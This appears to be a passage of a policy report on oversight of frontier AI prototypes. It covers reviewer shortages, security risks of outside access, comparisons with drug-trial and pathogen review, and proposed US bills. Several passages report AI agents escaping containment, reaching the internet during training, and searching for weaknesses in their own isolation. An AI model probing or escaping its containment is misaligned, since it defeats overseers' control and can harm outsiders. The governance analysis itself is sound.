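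A shortage of qualified reviewers is a bigger practical problem. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI, the government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, while *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If CAISI divided its money equally among them, it would have $3 million for each now and at least $20 million under Sexton's proposal.

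Building a single safety test can use up a large part of $3 million. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

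Testers also often share a single connection to a model, with a limit on how many requests they can send. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes this to the work being voluntary, which means "you have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would help with that problem, but it would not increase the number of trained reviewers. For the next few years, a duty to undergo testing could realistically cover only a few companies and a few of their models.

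### Leaked secrets and stolen weights

Giving outsiders access creates its own risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They drew on published research, reported incidents and discussions with 39 experts. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating that it makes the harm meaningfully easier, and a low rating that it contributes little or only indirectly. The table gives a selection, with a dash where they gave no rating.

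| What the reviewer can do or see | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental leak | Access left open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Read weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Change weights, including by fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
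| See test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A reviewer of a prototype may need several of the riskier kinds of access. Fine-tuning brings out hidden skills, and training data can show what behaviour the developer rewarded. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change weights the most dangerous kind of access overall. That danger is smaller for a prototype if the reviewer works on a separate copy that the developer later deletes. Theft remains just as serious, because a stolen prototype may have no refusal training.

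In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers full access to the software and weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody published the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Reviewers seldom need their own copy of a model. METR and Redwood, for example, used OpenAI's devices for their review.

Hurel and colleagues recommend similar precautions, including computing environments from which nobody can export data, logs of every session, security screening of staff, and passwords that expire automatically when the review ends. Reviewers can also do some useful work without access to the weights, such as reading the records of earlier escapes.

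The ratings are the researchers' judgements, which they call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the risks of access. The study also leaves out government reviewers. An agency with access to every developer's prototypes would be a more attractive target for spies than any one evaluator.

Outside testers can also lose control of a model. LawAI, a legal think tank, lists the UK's AI Security Institute alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures in 2026. A dangerous prototype can escape from anywhere it is run, so reviewers' systems need the same checks as the developer's.

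### Delay and foreign rivals

Castro (*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, 2026) accepts that worries about models such as Claude Mythos are legitimate but thinks government approval before release is the wrong response. Lyons (*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, 2026) also expects mandatory vetting to do little for security and significantly harm innovation and competition. American developers also lose some of their lead if they wait for permission while Chinese developers do not.

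This objection is stronger against review at release than against earlier review. At release the product is ready to sell, and every week of waiting costs revenue. A developer plans a large training run well in advance, so it can send its plans to a reviewer while it prepares the data and computers. A 30-day review that starts 60 days before the run causes no delay unless the reviewer finds a fault. Repeated reviews would cause much more delay, since a developer that had to wait 30 days after each of six changes to a model would lose half a year.

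The rivalry also gives a country a reason to want its prototypes reviewed. A month's delay shortens a developer's lead by at most a month, whereas a rival that stole the weights could erase nearly all of that lead at once. A review may protect the lead if it finds a security flaw before a thief does. This is a sound argument for inspecting security early, but a much weaker one for a long examination of a model that is already well guarded.

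### When the government abuses its power

Events in June 2026 showed why critics distrust government reviewers. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, according to Sexton, but faced no comparable restrictions.

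Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He points out that the government relied on verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation, and that nobody outside knew what would make the model safe enough to return. He expects any agency with power over releases to favour well-connected companies and punish those the government dislikes.

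The danger is real, but the government did this without any review law, using powers Congress had created for another purpose. Those powers would remain if Congress refused to pass a review law. Londoño himself thinks the informal process is worse in some ways than a formal one set up by Congress, which would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. A law can reduce the risk further by separating the people who test a model from those who can stop it, setting deadlines, and letting a court overrule the decision.

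### How US drug law treats an unfinished product

Politicians who want stricter review often point to medicines. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which companies prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Hassett was comparing the release of a model to the approval of a finished drug for sale. The rules on drug trials, which apply years earlier, are a more useful comparison for a research prototype.

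An American company can study a new compound in test tubes and animals without asking the FDA to approve each experiment. Before the first human trial, the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) has to file an investigational new drug application. The application describes the results of the animal studies, how the drug is made, the plan for the trial and the doctors who will run it. The sponsor may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. A separate ethics board also has to approve the trial.

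Oversight continues as more people take the drug. A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, and the last ones may involve several thousand. The sponsor has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. If the sponsor makes an important change to the plan, it tells the FDA and gets the ethics board's approval, but it normally doesn't have to wait another 30 days. The FDA can impose a hold at any point. The sponsor applies to sell the drug only after the trials.

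Human exposure therefore triggers the review of a drug, whether or not the drug is finished. Most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. An equivalent rule for AI would apply before a developer first ran a model in conditions where a failure could affect outsiders, such as reinforcement learning with software tools. The developer would file a plan describing the model's expected skills and how it would isolate, monitor and, in an emergency, stop the model. The developer could begin the run after 30 days if the regulator did not object. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to describe its isolation measures before the training runs of May 2026.

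The comparison with drug trials fails in at least two ways. The first volunteers in a drug trial know about the risk and agree to take it, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk, so consent cannot justify it as it does in medicine. Animal studies also help doctors choose a safe starting dose, but there is no established way to choose a safe starting level of access for a model.

The drug also stays the same chemical throughout the trial, whereas a model in training changes every day. A regulator could approve limits on the run, such as a maximum capability score and a list of permitted tools, and require a new filing only if the developer wanted to exceed them. Stopping a trial also protects everyone who has not yet taken the drug, but stopping a training run doesn't protect anyone from weights that somebody has already stolen.

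### Prior review of dangerous pathogen research

Research on dangerous pathogens is closer to AI in one important respect, because an accident can harm people who had nothing to do with the experiment. US law requires laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens and toxins to register with the government, and the people who handle them to pass a security check. Some experiments also need explicit government approval before they start, such as deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug where this could make the disease harder to control. These experiments can't start automatically after 30 days. The rules apply to private laboratories as well as public ones.

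A second kind of review applied only to research seeking public money. Under a 2017 framework, the US Department of Health and Human Services examined proposals to create or use pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential before deciding whether to fund the research. Reviewers considered whether the likely benefits justified the risk, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could contain the pathogen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of federal policy on such research.

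*Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that regulators could eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as they do high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. The question of whether a safer method is available would apply well to AI. For example, a reviewer could ask whether a test of hacking skill needs a computer with internet access.

Other parts of biology's review system do not apply to AI. Biologists can name a dangerous pathogen and describe what they plan to do to it, but an AI developer may not know which skills a training run will produce, so a list of forbidden experiments would miss unintended dangers. Review tied to public funding would cover almost no frontier AI development, because private companies pay for it. Inspecting a facility before work starts is also less reassuring for AI than for biology, because an agent may search for weaknesses in its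 own containment, whereas a virus escapes through an accident or a human act.

### Who wants review, and when

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants outsiders to test a model while it is still in training. Chan agrees that earlier testing would help, but told Axios that it is hard to build secure containment for something much more intelligent than the people building it.

Sexton's plan for Third Way puts the main decision at public release. Vetting would be mandatory, and a developer could not release a model that failed. He also wants evaluation to continue throughout development, and he would give defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model before the public gets it. He acknowledges that agencies such as the FDA can take years to act and that a White House could misuse the power.

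OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) also proposes a mandatory government evaluation before release, but only for the most capable models and only once CAISI has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the effectiveness of such a requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

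OpenAI's plan provides for more outside review of prototypes than its release rule suggests. Independent assessors would periodically examine highly capable internal deployments, internal monitoring and the security of frontier models. But companies would have to report only critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", so they would not have to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack if it involved only research models. When OpenAI published the plan, its agents had already reached the internet during training.

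The White House prefers voluntary access. Its June order, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development falls within the programme. Officials can learn about a prototype early this way, but only if its developer chooses to tell them. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, defends voluntary testing as a way to protect the public without letting officials hold models "hostage for political concessions".

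Londoño opposes government gatekeeping on principle, but he asks Congress for a clear legal regime that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. Such a regime could still include narrow duties to report or test.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that go further than the order. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would require a review by the National Security Agency (NSA). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) covers a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private auditors, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. The table compares what each would mean for a prototype.

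| Proposal | When outsiders become involved | Who could stop a model | Would it cover a prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Up to 30 days of review before release, with a possible 30 more | The NSA's recommendations generally bind, unless the review is late | Only once the developer plans to release it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | The Department of Homeland Security | No, it covers systems offered to others |
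| FRONTIER Act | Auditors report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Yes, an order can apply during development |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators regularly review the developer and its models | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Possibly, through reviews of the developer |

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would not have applied to that attack because it excludes incidents during structured testing and models that nobody outside the company can use. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the rules needed after the incidents of 2026, but Sexton complains that it never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

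Senate negotiators were also discussing whether to let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### Four duties of increasing weight

A law could require developers to notify the government that a prototype exists, report on how they handle it, let outsiders test it, or obtain approval before continuing. Much of the disagreement is about approval, the most demanding of these duties. The table gives one way to divide the duties.

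| Duty | What could start it | What the developer does | Does work have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | Plans for a very large training run | States the run's expected size, purpose and access to tools | No |
| Report | Practical use by staff, or an escape from restrictions | Describes the use, the safeguards and any incident | No |
| Test | A jump in dangerous skills, or tools that could affect outsiders | Gives reviewers a checkpoint, records and a chance to attack the isolation | Only if they find a serious fault |
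| Obtain approval | Evidence that the model could cause a catastrophe if containment failed | Submits a safety case and answers objections | Yes |

Notification is the easiest requirement to justify. It takes a few hours of work and reveals few secrets if the regulator keeps it confidential, so it is reasonable even if all we know is that some large runs might be dangerous. Reporting takes more work, but companies already collect most of the information for their own safety reviews. It also addresses the objection that a developer may understate its risks, because regulators can compare the developer's report with later incidents and other developers' reports.

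The case for a duty to test depends heavily on whether outsiders can find something useful without leaking the model. The duty should therefore start with the few developers whose prototypes are most capable, and focus on isolation and monitoring, where early results are most reliable. A small laboratory would normally have at most a duty to notify, unless its model showed a specific dangerous skill.

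Approval is justified only when all four premises hold strongly for a particular kind of model. Anthropic's draft bill sets a similarly high bar for blocking a model's release or use. It requires a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Having a judge then make the decision is a sensible protection against political abuse, but a court may be too slow for a run that is already going wrong. A regulator could have the power to order a pause of a few days, which would end unless a judge extended it.

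Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. A trial can then begin under the drug rules, but an experiment must wait under the pathogen rules. Letting the developer proceed protects it from a slow or hostile agency, but could let dangerous models through if the agency has too few staff. For most prototypes the drug rule is the better choice, since most are harmless and unnecessary delay does real harm. For a model that has already shown it can break into well-defended systems, the pathogen rule is safer, provided the regulator has enough reviewers to meet its deadlines and the developer can go to court if it misses them.
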